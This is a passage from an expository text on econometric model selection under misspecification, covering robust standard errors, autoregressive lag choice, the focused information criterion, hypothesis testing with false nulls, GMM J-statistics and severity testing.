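Apart from a scale factor that cancels, the score is $y_{t-1}u_t$ and $Q=1.25$. The variance of a single score is $1.25\times1.05=1.3125$. The textbook formula uses only this variance and gives $V=1.3125/1.25^2=0.84$. But neighbouring scores have a covariance of −0.17, which enters twice, once for each neighbour. So $\Omega=1.3125-0.34=0.9725$ and $V=0.622$. With 200 observations, the correct standard error is 0.056, while the textbook formula gives 0.065.

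The textbook formula can also understate the variance of an estimate. An economist who treated the same series as independent draws around an unknown average would put the variance of her estimated average at $1.25/n$. The true variance is $(1+0.5)^2/n=2.25/n$, because neighbouring quarters tend to be high or low together. Her 95% confidence interval would contain the true average only about 86% of the time. Buja and colleagues find that in theory the two kinds of standard error can differ by any amount, in either direction.

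A software package's "robust" option may not fix this. The most common version assumes independent observations, so it leaves out the covariances and would again give 0.84 for the AR(1).

In *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2012), the statistician David Freedman objected to the use of sandwich errors. They add little when a model is nearly correct, because the usual standard errors are then nearly correct too. If the model is badly wrong, they give a reliable margin of error around a number that may mean nothing. In the training example, the economist could not tell from any standard error, robust or not, that 7 pounds is the wrong answer. Freedman's objection has much less force for forecasting, where a false model's coefficients can be exactly what the forecaster needs.

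### Noise, approximation error and estimation error

Let $m$ be the best possible forecast of $y$, made by someone who knows the DGP and the whole past. Let $m_k$ be the forecast from an AR($k$) with its pseudo-true coefficients, and $\hat m_k$ the forecast from the same model with estimated coefficients. The forecaster's error is

$$y-\hat m_k=(y-m)+(m-m_k)+(m_k-\hat m_k).$$

Suppose first that she estimated the coefficients on separate data. When we square this and take the average, the cross-products vanish. Nothing known in advance predicts $y-m$, and $m-m_k$ is uncorrelated with the $k$ lags, since otherwise some other coefficients would forecast better. This leaves

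$$E(y-\hat m_k)^2=\underbrace{E(y-m)^2}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{E(m-m_k)^2}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{E(m_k-\hat m_k)^2}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

No model can reduce the noise. Adding lags reduces the approximation error but increases the estimation error.

To see how large the estimation error is, write $\sigma_k^2$ for the noise and approximation error together. By the textbook formula, the estimated coefficient on a regressor with variance $s^2$ has a variance of about $\sigma_k^2/(ns^2)$. Multiplying the mistake in the coefficient by the regressor adds $s^2$ times this to the squared forecast error, which is $\sigma_k^2/n$ whatever the regressor is. With $k$ coefficients, the average squared error is therefore about

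$$\sigma_k^2\left(1+\frac kn\right).$$

The textbook variance is wrong for the AR(1), as shown above, but with normal shocks and a large sample, the formula that uses it still holds, even though every AR($k$) is false. A forecaster normally extends the same series that she used for estimation, so her estimates are slightly correlated with the next error. The correction for this correlation cancels the correction to the variance.

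For the moving average with coefficient 0.5, $\sigma_k^2=1+3/(4^{k+2}-4)$. The table gives the average squared error with and without the cost of estimation.

| Lags, $k$ | Coefficients known | $n=50$ | $n=200$ | $n=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2500 | 1.2500 | 1.2500 | 1.2500 |
| 1 | 1.0500 | 1.0710 | 1.0553 | 1.0511 |
| 2 | 1.0119 | 1.0524 | 1.0220 | 1.0139 |
| 3 | 1.0029 | 1.0631 | 1.0180 | 1.0060 |
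| 4 | 1.0007 | 1.0808 | 1.0207 | 1.0047 |
| 5 | 1.0002 | 1.1002 | 1.0252 | 1.0052 |
| Best $k$ | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

With 50 observations, the AR(2) forecasts best. Its squared error consists of 1 for noise, 0.012 for approximation and 0.040 for estimation. The AR(5) is the closest of the six to the truth, but at this sample size it forecasts worse than the AR(1).

By the same formula, the AR(3) starts to predict better than the AR(2) at 110 observations, the AR(4) better than the AR(3) at 451, and the AR(5) better than the AR(4) at 1,815. Each further lag needs about four times as much data, because it removes only about a quarter as much approximation error as the lag before it. Collecting 451 quarterly observations would take 113 years.

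The choice of $k$ makes little difference near the best value. At $n=200$, using two or four lags instead of three raises the squared error by less than half a percent, while using no lags raises it by 23%.

The true model is simple enough to forecast with, but it isn't among the forecaster's candidates. It is a moving average with only one coefficient to estimate, so at $n=50$ its squared error would be about 1.02, lower than that of any autoregression.

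The factor $1+k/n$ understates the prediction error of large models. Broersen (2000), in *Finite Sample Criteria for Autoregressive Order Selection*, warns that once the largest candidate order exceeds about a tenth of the number of observations, the prediction error also depends on the estimation algorithm. In a regression with independent observations and normal regressors, the exact factor is $(n-1)/(n-k-1)$. With 100 observations and 5 regressors, this is 1.053 instead of 1.05. With 50 regressors it is 2.02 instead of 1.5, and with 90 it is 11 instead of 1.9.

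Leeb (2008), in *Evaluation and selection of models for out-of-sample prediction*, studies samples in which a good model may have nearly as many parameters as there are observations, and no candidate need be correct. He finds that criteria based on the large-sample approximation, including AIC and BIC, can perform anywhere from satisfactorily to completely unreasonably in such samples. Two older criteria, generalized cross-validation and Tukey's $S_p$, estimate the prediction error well. In one of his simulations, they did so for a choice among more than a million models with 1,300 observations.

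### When another regressor pays

The same accounting gives a rule for a single regressor. Let $x$ be the part of a new variable that the existing regressors don't predict, with variance $s^2$ and coefficient $\beta$, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the error once $x$ is in the equation. Leaving $x$ out adds $\beta^2s^2$ to the squared forecast error, and putting it in adds $\sigma^2/n$. Including it therefore improves forecasts only if

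$$\beta^2s^2>\frac{\sigma^2}{n},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \tau^2=\frac{n\beta^2s^2}{\sigma^2}>1.$$

Here $\tau$ is the population t-value, the true coefficient divided by the standard error $\sigma/(s\sqrt n)$.

If the standardised effect, $\beta s/\sigma$, is 0.02, a one-standard-deviation rise in $x$ moves $y$ by 2% of the standard deviation of the error. Then $\tau^2=0.0004n$, so including $x$ improves prediction only when $n$ exceeds 2,500, which is about ten years of daily stock prices or 208 years of monthly inflation.

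A false model can forecast better than a true one. If the data come from an AR(1) process with a coefficient of 0.05, a forecaster who estimates that coefficient will do worse than one who sets it to zero, until the sample reaches about 400 observations.

Claeskens and Hjort (2026), in *Focused Information Criteria*, call the break-even distance a *tolerance radius*. The smaller model gives better estimates if the extra parameter is within one standard error of the value that model assumes. Hjort and Claeskens (2003), in *Rejoinder to the discussants*, had used the idea to answer critics who thought subset selection should find every non-zero coefficient. They replied that for many purposes it hardly matters whether a coefficient is 0.01 or exactly zero, and that the noise from estimating it could make predictions worse.

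The rule depends only on what Haavelmo called factual influence. The closure of the main port fails the test even if its $\beta$ is large, because $s^2$ is small.

The rule also applies to one regressor at a time, given the others in the equation. Say two regressors have equal coefficients, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, with $n\beta^2/\sigma^2=5$. Each has $\tau^2\approx0.49$ when the other is in the equation, so neither seems worth keeping. But dropping one raises $\tau^2$ for the other to about 19, so the economist has to drop them one at a time.

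The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows $\tau$. The squared estimated t-value, $t^2$, overestimates $\tau^2$ by about 1 on average, so to judge whether $\tau^2$ exceeds 1, an economist should check whether $t^2$ exceeds 2. In large samples, choosing by AIC is equivalent. She will then include a worthless regressor about 16% of the time, and one exactly at the break-even point about 35% of the time.

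One real example is a yearly index of the liver condition of Arctic cod from 1859 to 2012. The AIC scores reported in *Recent advances in statistical methodology applied to the Hjort liver index* (2026) imply that the second lag has a squared t-value of about 2.2, barely above the 2 or so needed for AIC to favor including it. The first lag clearly belongs in the model, since it improves the fit about sixty times as much.

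A larger sample helps with an effect of fixed size, because $\tau$ grows with $n$. But at any sample size some effects are near the break-even point, and their estimated t-values still have a standard error of about 1. *Focused Information Criterion for Locally Misspecified Vector Autoregressive Models* (Lohmeyer, Palm and colleagues, 2018) shows that selecting or averaging models remains suboptimal because such effects can't be estimated precisely.

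Instead of fully including or excluding a regressor, a forecaster who knew $\tau$ could multiply its estimated coefficient by $\tau^2/(1+\tau^2)$. At the break-even point, this would halve the expected squared error that either choice adds to the forecast. Müller and Stock take a similar, Bayesian approach in *Forecasts in a Slightly Misspecified Finite Order VAR*. They assume that the errors of a finite autoregression remain slightly predictable, possibly at long lags, and they use that predictability cautiously. On 132 monthly US series, their method improved on ordinary autoregressive forecasts by about as much as their theory and simulations implied. This is evidence that real series contain many effects too small to estimate individually.

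Hector (2026), in *How useful is a wrong model?*, makes a related calculation for a regression line that fits imperfectly. The aim is to estimate each person's expected outcome from one noisy measurement per person. Suppose the noise has variance 4 and the line's average squared bias is 1. If we ignore the error from estimating the line, the average squared error is 4 for the measurement alone and 1 for the line alone. Combining them, with a weight of 0.8 on the line, reduces the error to 0.8. The best weight on a false line is always above zero, so even a wrong model is useful in this sense. But with one measurement per person, the data can't separate the noise from the line's bias, so the researcher has to use outside judgement to set the weight.

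### Different purposes, different best models

So far, "best" has meant best at forecasting the next observation. Economists often want something else from the same model, such as an impulse response, which is the effect of a one-unit shock on the series some number of quarters later.

In the moving-average example, a shock has an effect of 0.5 after one quarter and no effect after two. The AR(1), with its pseudo-true coefficient, puts the effect after two quarters at $0.4^2=0.16$. An AR(0) puts it at zero, which no model can improve on, but it is right only because it assumes every effect is zero, whatever the data. It therefore misses the effect after one quarter, and with 200 observations it gave the worst forecasts of the next quarter in the table, while the AR(3) gave the best.

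Hansen ran a large simulation of this problem. His DGP was

$$y_t=ay_{t-1}+e_t-ge_{t-1},$$

with normal shocks, and he let $a$ and $g$ each take ten values between −0.9 and 0.9. The candidates were again autoregressions, all of them false unless $a=g$, when the series is pure noise. For each of the 100 combinations he drew 100,000 samples of 200 observations, and found the order that estimated the second and the sixth impulse responses with the smallest average squared error.

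At $a=0.5$ and $g=0.9$, the best order was 10 for the second response and 0 for the sixth, perhaps because the true sixth response is much closer to zero. The $m$th response is $(a-g)a^{m-1}$, which gives −0.2 for the second and −0.0125 for the sixth. An AR(0) estimates both as zero. That is a serious error for the second response, but the error of 0.0125 for the sixth is small compared with the standard error of a single autoregressive coefficient estimated from 200 observations, which is roughly $1/\sqrt{200}\approx0.07$.

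A tiny effect can still matter if it is what one wants to know. Hjort and Claeskens describe Hjort's analysis of sprint speed skating, which estimated how much a skater's 500-metre time depended on whether his last turn was in the inner or outer lane. The difference was 0.06 seconds, and estimating it required a model with seven parameters per championship. Someone predicting race times could have ignored the difference, but the delegates to the International Skating Union had to decide whether the race was fair. They changed the rules, and from the 1998 Olympics skaters raced the distance twice.

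The goal may also be an accurate margin of error rather than a good single estimate. A small model can have a low squared error because it accepts some bias in exchange for less variance, but its confidence interval reflects only the variance. If the bias is as large as the standard error, a nominal 95% interval contains the truth about 83% of the time.

A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts several series from the past values of all of them. *Double Robustness of Local Projections and Some Unpleasant VARithmetic* (Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with few or a moderate number of lags, the usual VAR confidence interval for an impulse response can contain the true response far less often than it should, even when the misspecification is small. A local projection instead regresses the outcome at a given horizon directly on the shock and some controls. Its interval keeps the right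 coverage even when the misspecification is large enough to detect almost surely.

The 2024 version of the paper includes a simulation, based on a published study of oil shocks, in which a VAR with 18 lags generates the data. VARs with 12 lags, or with a number chosen by AIC, gave confidence intervals that missed the true impulse response too often at medium and long horizons. Adding lags improved coverage but made the intervals as wide as those from local projections. A lag length that is good for forecasting can therefore make impulse response estimates look more precise than they are.

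### The focused information criterion

If the best model depends on the purpose, the method of choosing should take that purpose into account. Claeskens and Hjort proposed such a method in 2003, the focused information criterion (FIC). The researcher first names a *focus*, the quantity she wants to estimate. The FIC estimates the average squared error of each candidate's estimate of the focus, and she picks the candidate with the lowest estimated error.

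Average squared error is squared bias plus variance, and bias is the hard part to estimate. The FIC takes a wide model that contains all the candidates and treats its estimate $\hat\theta_{\text{wide}}$ as unbiased. The gap between $\hat\theta_{\text{wide}}$ and a candidate's estimate $\hat\theta_m$ is then an estimate of the candidate's bias. Squaring the gap exaggerates the squared bias, because some of the gap is chance. The excess is the variance of the gap, which in large samples is $V_{\text{wide}}-V_m$. Subtracting that, and adding the candidate's own variance $V_m$, gives

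$$(\hat\theta_{\text{wide}}-\hat\theta_m)^2+2V_m-V_{\text{wide}}.$$

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose a wide model estimates an impulse response of 0.34 with a variance of 0.010, and a small model estimates 0.24 with a variance of 0.004. The formula gives 0.010 for the wide model and $0.010+0.008-0.010=0.008$ for the small one, so it ranks the small model first, though that model's estimate is probably biased.

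Claeskens and Hjort illustrate the method on 691 people with diabetes and 32 possible regressions for the risk of serious eye disease. AIC selects the same model for everybody, adding pulse rate and protein in the urine to the two variables that are in every model. The FIC's choice depends on the patient. For men with high body mass and a fast pulse but neither protein in the urine nor swelling in the eye, the best single addition is body-mass index. For similar men who have the swelling but no protein, it is a measure of blood sugar. For the two groups with protein in the urine, the FIC makes the same choice as AIC.

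The focus makes no difference when one candidate is the other with one parameter added. The focus then scales the bias and the standard error equally, so it cancels and leaves the earlier comparison of $t^2$ with 2. With two or more extra parameters, a model can be good for one focus and bad for another.

Hansen tested the FIC against AIC on the same ARMA processes, with 50,000 samples for each combination. The table, which is based on his published ratios, shows the number of combinations in which each method gave the lower root mean squared error.

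| Focus | FIC lower | AIC lower | Equal to two decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second impulse response | 25 | 73 | 2 |
| Sixth impulse response | 85 | 9 | 6 |

For the second response, the FIC won mainly when $a$ and $g$ were close together, so that the series was nearly pure noise. When they were equal, its error was less than a fifth of AIC's. Ten of its 25 wins are of this kind, and all ten are really the same process. At its worst, with $a=0.3$ and $g=0.9$, its error was 3.3 times AIC's. (Hansen's text gives the 0.9 a minus sign, but his table has it positive, and the mirror-image case, with both signs reversed, has almost the same ratio.)

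One possible reason for these losses is that the FIC treats the impulse response as linear in the coefficients. In an autoregression, the second response is $b_1^2+b_2$, which is close to linear only when $b_1$ is small. In the worst case, $b_1$ is −0.6.

The FIC's wins on the sixth response are less impressive than they look, because that response is close to zero in most of the 100 processes, so a method that leans towards short autoregressions will do well. Most of the FIC's losses came at $a=0.9$ or $a=-0.9$, where shocks last and the response can be large. With $a=0.9$ and $g=0.5$, for example, the true response is 0.24 and the FIC's error was 1.8 times the AIC's. Hansen called the FIC an "intriguing challenger" that deserves scrutiny, which seems about right given these results.

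Hansen also objected to the theory. The FIC used the textbook variance, which is generally wrong when the model is false, and its derivation assumed that the true model was among the candidates, which he wanted economists to stop assuming.

The original derivation also assumes that the extra parameters shrink towards zero in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. If they stayed fixed, the bias from leaving them out would eventually outweigh any reduction in variance, and the widest model would always do best in a large enough sample. Critics found the assumption unrealistic. Hjort and Claeskens answered that they don't believe a parameter changes when the sample goes from 100 to 101. The assumption keeps bias and variance similar in size, so the large-sample formulas describe the trade-off in the actual sample.

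Later versions of the FIC drop this device and compare each candidate with a fixed wide model, which can be the raw data with no assumed distribution. Claeskens and Hjort apply one of them to the birthweights of 480 girls born in Oslo, to estimate quantiles such as the weight that 90% of the babies fall below. They compare estimates taken directly from the data with estimates from a normal distribution and a three-parameter t distribution. The normal estimates have a sizeable bias. The t estimates have very little, and they are better than the raw-data estimates because they vary less. This comparison is valid even if birthweights don't follow a t distribution.

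Some of the evidence favouring the FIC comes from counting how often it selects the correct model. Pandhare and Ramanathan (2018), in *The focused information criterion for stochastic model selection problems using M-estimators*, report that it outperforms AIC and matches BIC on this measure. A researcher who thinks that none of her candidates is correct can't use this measure, and would want to know how far each method's estimate of the focus was from the truth.

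## Testing null hypotheses that cannot be exactly true

Economists usually decide whether a variable belongs in an equation by testing the null hypothesis that its coefficient is exactly zero. In a large sample, a test at the 5% level rejects the null if the estimated t-value is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen 5% of the time if the null were true. The power of the test is the probability that it rejects the null when the null is false. But in an economy where almost everything has some effect on almost everything else, a coefficient of exactly zero would be a coincidence. If the null is certainly false, an economist who fails to reject it has not collected enough data.

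### Rejection as a matter of sample size

In 1938 the statistician Joseph Berkson claimed that the chi-square test would reject a normal curve fitted to some 200,000 real observations of any physical quantity. Since statisticians agree that a large sample is better than a small one, he argued, there is no use in testing the small one if they already know what the large one will show, and the test on the large one "is no test at all". Lindsay and Liu (2009), in *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World*, start from Box's remark that all models are wrong and conclude that every model will clearly fail in a large enough sample. Gelman and Shalizi, in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, think that a fairly moderate amount of data is often enough to reject any model now in use in the social sciences.

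The same thing happens in a regression. Take a variable with a standardised effect of 0.02, as in the earlier example, so that its population t-value is $\tau=0.02\sqrt n$. The power of a 5% test is

$$\Phi(\tau-1.96)+\Phi(-\tau-1.96),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The last column of the table shows how including the variable changes the average squared forecast error, as a share of the error variance. By the rule given earlier, the change is $1/n-0.02^2$.

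| Observations | $\tau$ | Chance that the test rejects | Change in squared forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 5% | +0.96% |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | 17% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 52% | −0.03% |
| 100,000 | 6.3 | nearly 100% | −0.04% |

The coefficient is the same in every row. With 100 observations, the test rejects the null about as often as it would if the coefficient were zero, and with 100,000 it almost always rejects it.

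The test is also a poor guide to forecasting. The variable starts to improve forecasts at 2,500 observations, when the test would still leave it out 83% of the time. The chance of rejection doesn't reach one half until about 9,600 observations, so between those two sample sizes a forecaster who relies on the test will usually drop a variable that would have helped slightly. With 100,000 observations she will keep it, but it will reduce her squared error by only 0.04%.

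Some statisticians have proposed requiring stronger evidence when samples are larger. Spanos (2023), in *Revisiting the Large n (Sample Size) Problem*, traces the idea to Erich Lehmann, who suggested in 1958 that the significance level should fall as the sample grows. In 1982 I. J. Good proposed multiplying the p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if the null were true) by $\sqrt{n/100}$. A p-value of 0.01 from 10,000 observations then becomes 0.1. Michaelides (2021), in *Large sample size bias in empirical finance*, offers a rule of thumb for finance and argues that properly adjusting for sample size would leave far fewer significant findings.

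These rules delay rejection of a false null but don't prevent it. With an effect of 0.02 and 100,000 observations, a typical p-value is about 0.25 in a billion, and Good's correction raises it only to 8 in a billion.

A Bayesian can favour a null hypothesis that a significance test rejects on the same data, as Dennis Lindley pointed out in 1957. Suppose she gives the null a probability of one half and, if it is false, expects the standardised effect to follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A t-value of 1.96 from 100,000 observations rejects the null at the 5% level, but it raises her odds on the null from evens to about 46 to 1. This makes sense only if she thinks the effect may be zero, or much smaller than the standard error, which here is 0.003. An economist who is sure that the null is false has no reason to give it a probability of one half.

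False nulls also make some theories too easy to support. If no coefficient is exactly zero, a large sample will refute any theory that implies one is. But if a theory implies only that a coefficient is positive, it has about an even chance of getting the sign right even if it is worthless, and with enough data the result will be highly significant. The psychologist Paul Meehl complained that a theory tested this way runs only "a feeble risk". Qin (2023), in *Redirect the Probability Approach in Econometrics Towards PAC Learning, Part II*, finds a similar bias in econometric tests of whether a regressor is correlated with the error. Economists usually expect such a correlation, but they make it the alternative rather than the null, and can try different auxiliary variables until the test rejects the null.

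### Letting tests choose the model

Granger and colleagues accept that tests have a role in assessing economic theories but think it is a mistake to use them to choose between models. A test requires one of the models to be the null, usually the smaller one. When the data barely distinguish the two models, the test nearly always fails to reject the null, whether or not the null is the better model.

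The 5% significance level is a convention that has nothing to do with how much harm a bad choice would do. Granger and colleagues cite a study by Fomby and Guilkey of the Durbin–Watson test, which checks whether neighbouring errors in a regression are correlated. The study suggests a level of about 50% when an economist uses the test to decide whether to re-estimate the regression with AR(1) errors. In forecasting, the rule of including one extra variable when its $t^2$ exceeds 2 amounts to a test at the 16% level.

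If neither model is a special case of the other, it isn't clear which should be the null. Some econometricians test each model as the null in turn, but they may then reject both or neither. The usual tests also fix the chance of wrongly rejecting the null at 5% for every value of its parameters, which can be unreasonable. For example, suppose the null is an AR(1) and the alternative is an MA(1), whose first autocorrelation always lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If the data come from an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.9, their first autocorrelation is 0.9, which no MA(1) can match, so a sensible test would almost never choose the MA(1), rather than choosing it 5% of the time.

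Tests compare only two models at a time, so choosing from a longer list takes a series of tests, and their order can change the result. This can happen with the earlier example of two regressors with a correlation of 0.95, each of which seemed worthless when the other was in the equation. An economist who starts by testing the first will probably drop it and then find that the second is highly significant. A colleague who starts with the second will probably end up with the first. Although they have the same data and follow the same rule, they will give different advice to a government that can control only one of the two variables.

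A series of tests also makes it hard to control the overall error rate. If an economist tests twenty unrelated variables, none of which has any effect, she has a 64% chance of finding at least one that is significant at the 5% level.

Granger and colleagues prefer to calculate a selection criterion such as AIC or BIC for every candidate, which amounts to testing every pair with a critical value set by the penalty for extra parameters. No model then has the advantage of being the null, and the order of calculation doesn't matter. They acknowledge that the economist still has to choose the penalty. They would also run one general test on the selected model and treat a rejection as a sign that the candidate set needs to be larger. If every candidate is false, a sufficiently powerful test will always reject the selected model in a large enough sample, so economists also need a way to judge how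 large the failure is.

### Over-identified models and the J-statistic

Econometricians call an economic model over-identified if it implies more restrictions on the data than it has parameters. Suppose that, in a model, an extra year of schooling raises everyone's wages by the same percentage. Two reforms, years apart, each raised the school-leaving age, and an economist uses each to estimate this percentage. The first reform gives an estimate of 10% and the second 16%. The estimates are independent, and each has a standard error of 2 percentage points.

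The generalised method of moments (GMM) combines such information. A moment condition is a requirement that a certain average be zero at the true parameter values. GMM estimates are the parameter values that bring the sample averages as close to zero as possible, with weights that determine how much each condition counts. If the model is true, the most precise estimate here gives the two reforms equal weight and is 13%, with a standard error of 1.4 points.

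The J-statistic measures how far the conditions still are from holding, relative to sampling error, when the weights are the efficient ones. In this example,

$$J=\frac{(16-10)^2}{2^2+2^2}=4.5.$$

If the model were true, $J$ would be this large only about 3% of the time, so a J-test at the 5% level rejects the model.

Suppose the model is false because the second reform affected pupils who gained more from staying at school. The two estimates then refer to different groups, and a combined estimate is an average over the groups that depends on the weights. Even with unlimited data, an economist who gave the first reform three quarters of the weight would get a different answer from one who weighted the two equally. The "efficient" estimator is therefore no longer a more precise way of estimating the same thing. Andrews and colleagues stress that economists who choose a different estimator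 for a misspecified model also choose a different quantity to estimate.

They looked at how economists handle this in empirical papers that the *American Economic Review* published between 2020 and 2024. A keyword search found 36 papers that used GMM or related methods, 22 of which had over-identified models. Only 3 of the 22 reported J-tests or J-statistics, and 14 reported no results with efficient weights. Informal checks were much more common, with 25 of the 36 papers using a visual or similar check of fit, such as plotting the model's predictions for the moments against the data.

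Many economists therefore seem to accept that their models are false, and to choose weights for the features they want the model to match. Some do so explicitly, for example by giving more weight to large trade flows in a model of world trade. Others weight every condition equally, but then the estimate depends on the units. Measuring an error in dollars rather than thousands of dollars makes it a thousand times larger, and its square a million times larger, so that condition counts for far more.

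In *Discussion*, Kaido suggests several reasons why formal tests are rare. A test can indicate that a model is wrong but gives little guidance on how to fix it, and a non-significant result doesn't mean the model is right. Economists may also worry about how testing a model first will affect their later inferences.

Andrews and colleagues recommend reporting the J-statistic anyway, because it limits how far a researcher can move an estimate by changing the weights. Let $\hat\theta$ be the efficient estimate and $\hat\sigma$ its standard error. In large samples, the estimates that a researcher can reach with a standard error of at most $\sqrt{1+\tau^2}\,\hat\sigma$ fill the interval

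$$\hat\theta\pm\tau\sqrt J\,\hat\sigma.$$

Here $\tau$ sets how much precision the researcher gives up and is not a t-value. In the schooling example, $\sqrt J\,\hat\sigma=2.12\times1.41=3$ percentage points. A researcher can report anything from about 12.1% to 13.9% if she accepts 10% more variance, and anything from 10% to 16% if she accepts twice the variance.

A second, more worrying result is that a researcher can find weights that give a t-value of nearly $\sqrt J$ or more against any value she wants to reject. If $\sqrt J$ is above 1.96, she can reject any hypothesis at the 5% level, including one that fits the efficient estimate perfectly. With a weight of 1.8 on the first reform and −0.8 on the second, the estimate is 5.2% with a standard error of 3.94 points. The estimate is 1.98 standard errors below 13%, so she could reject an effect of 13%.

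A reader would notice the negative weight in this simple case, but it would be harder to spot in a weighting matrix for thirty moments. Kaido suggests allowing only simpler matrices, such as diagonal ones, which weight each moment separately. That works well here because the weights on the reforms would then lie between 0 and 1, and no choice of weights could move the estimate more than 1.5 standard errors from 13%.

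Passing the J-test doesn't rule out such manipulation. Andrews and colleagues obtained J-statistics for six papers. The J-test rejected a model at the 5% level in only one of them, but in three, at least one specification had a $\sqrt J$ above 1.96. One of these specifications had three more conditions than parameters and a $\sqrt J$ of 2.16. The J-test adjusts for the extra conditions and gives a p-value of 0.20, but the limit on what reweighting can do is not adjusted for them. Six papers are too few to show how common this is.

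The theory behind both results assumes that the misspecification is about as large as the sampling error. If it is much larger, the usual GMM standard errors are wrong as well, and Andrews and colleagues recommend robust ones, which none of the 36 papers appears to use.

### Nulls that allow for a false model

Economists can also replace the exact null with one that might be true. In 1954 Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed putting a tolerance zone around the null, so that a test rejects only if the departure is large enough to matter. For a single coefficient, the null becomes that the standardised effect lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, where $\delta$ is the largest effect the economist is willing to ignore.

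An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Its null is that the effect is at least $\delta$ in size, so rejecting it is evidence that the effect is negligible. A common version rejects the null at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

Suppose that the true effect is 0.02 and the economist will ignore any effect between -0.05 and 0.05. With 100 observations, the confidence interval is too wide to fit inside that range, so she can't conclude that the effect is negligible. Her chance of reaching that conclusion is 41% with 2,500 observations and 91% with 10,000. If her estimate from 10,000 observations is 0.02, the interval runs from 0.004 to 0.036. She can then reject zero and conclude that the effect is too small to matter.

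Choosing $\delta$ is difficult, and Lindsay and Liu note that Hodges and Lehmann said little about how to do it. Forecasting offers a natural choice, since a variable helps only if its population t-value is above 1 in size. A 5% test of the null that the variable does *not* help rejects when the estimated t-value is above about 2.65 in size. But if including a useless variable is no worse than omitting a useful one, this threshold is too strict. Granger and colleagues' objection still applies because the test favours the null, even though the null is now believable.

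The economist Quang Vuong proposed a different null in 1989, that two models are equally close to the DGP in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both can be false. For each observation $i$, let $d_i$ be the log-likelihood under the first fitted model minus the log-likelihood under the second. If the observations are independent and the two best-fitting distributions differ, the statistic

$$\frac{\sqrt n\,\bar d}{s_d}$$

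has approximately a standard normal distribution when the null is true. Here $\bar d$ is the average of the $d_i$ and $s_d$ is their standard deviation. A large positive value favours the first model, and a large negative value favours the second.

Testing which of two false models is closer to the truth can require a lot of data. In the earlier recession example, recessions occurred in 20% of quarters, and the two models put the chance at 30% and 10%. The 30% model's log-likelihood minus the 10% model's is $\log(0.3/0.1)=1.10$ in a recession quarter and $\log(0.7/0.9)=-0.25$ in any other quarter. This difference has an average of 0.019 and a standard deviation of 0.54. If quarters are independent, the test has only a 7% chance of finding that the 30% model is closer with 200 quarters of data. It would need about 3,200 quarters, or 800 years, to have an even chance.

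Vuong's null is probably never exactly true either, since two different models will rarely be equally far from the DGP. But rejecting it is more informative, because the sign of the statistic indicates which model is closer. The closer model may still forecast worse in a small sample, as the AR(5) did with 50 observations, because Vuong's null compares the models at their pseudo-true values and so leaves out the error from estimating them. The normal approximation also fails if the two models' best-fitting distributions are the same, which can happen when one model is a special case of the other. Tests of equal forecast accuracy compare prediction losses in a similar way.

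Lindsay and Liu use sample size to measure how good a model is. Their model credibility index, $N^*$, is the sample size at which a chosen test would reject the model half the time. $N^*$ is larger the closer the model is to the DGP, and is infinite only when the model is true.

In their main example, Lindsay and Liu fit a normal distribution to the blood pressures of 1,239 women. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative distributions, rejected normality with a p-value of 0.0016. They then drew many smaller samples from the same data. The test rejected normality in 13% of samples of 100, so blood pressures in a sample of that size look very much like draws from a normal distribution. It rejected normality in half of the samples of 315, so $N^*=315$. Two other tests gave $N^*$ values of 220 and 240.

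For the effect of 0.02, $N^*$ is about 9,600 if the model omits the variable and the test is a 5% t-test. This is 3.84 times the sample size at which the variable starts to help forecasts, and the ratio is the same for any single coefficient because $1.96^2=3.84$. A forecaster who used the smaller model until it stopped being credible would therefore keep it too long. Lindsay and Liu say they are interested in description rather than prediction.

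The index is also hard to estimate. Lindsay and Liu warn that the estimated rejection rate is quite uncertain unless the full sample is at least ten times the size of the smaller ones. For the blood pressures the ratio is only about four, so 315 is a rough figure for any population beyond these 1,239 women. An economist with 200 quarters of data could reliably measure $N^*$ only if it were about 20 or less, which would mean the model was very bad.

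### Severity

Deborah Mayo and Aris Spanos defend testing, but they want economists to do more than accept or reject a null. In *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (2006), they say that a claim passes a severe test if the data agree with the claim and the test would very probably have given a result that agreed with it less well if the claim were false.

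Their example is a test of whether an average, say the concentration of lead in blood, is above 12. The standard deviation of individual readings is 2. After a rejection, the severity of the claim that the average exceeds some value $\mu_1$ is the probability of getting a sample average no higher than the observed one, if the true average were $\mu_1$:

$$SEV(\mu>\mu_1)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar x-\mu_1}{2/\sqrt n}\right).$$

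A result that only just rejects at the 2.5% level, with a t-value of 1.96, means different things at different sample sizes.

| Observations | Sample average | Severity of "above 12.1" | Severity of "above 12.2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.78 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 12.39 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 400 | 12.20 | 0.83 | 0.48 |

(Mayo and Spanos print 0.933, 0.833 and 0.500 for the claim that the average is above 12.1, but these figures fit 12.2.) The larger the sample, the smaller the departure from 12 that a barely significant result supports. This addresses the false-null argument, because a rejection can be evidence of how far the average is from 12 even if everyone already knows that it isn't exactly 12.

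Severity also guards against reading too much into a failure to reject. With 100 observations and a sample average of 12.3, the test doesn't reject a true average of 12. But the claim that the true average is at most 12.1 has a severity of only 0.16, because if it were 12.1, a sample average above 12.3 would occur 16% of the time. The claim that it is at most 13 has a severity of over 0.999.

Economists could get the same numbers from confidence intervals. The value that the average exceeds with severity 0.95 is the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, as Mayo and Spanos acknowledge. They argue that severity is easier to interpret and doesn't tie the economist to one confidence level. The practical gain seems small for someone who already reports intervals and pays attention to both ends.

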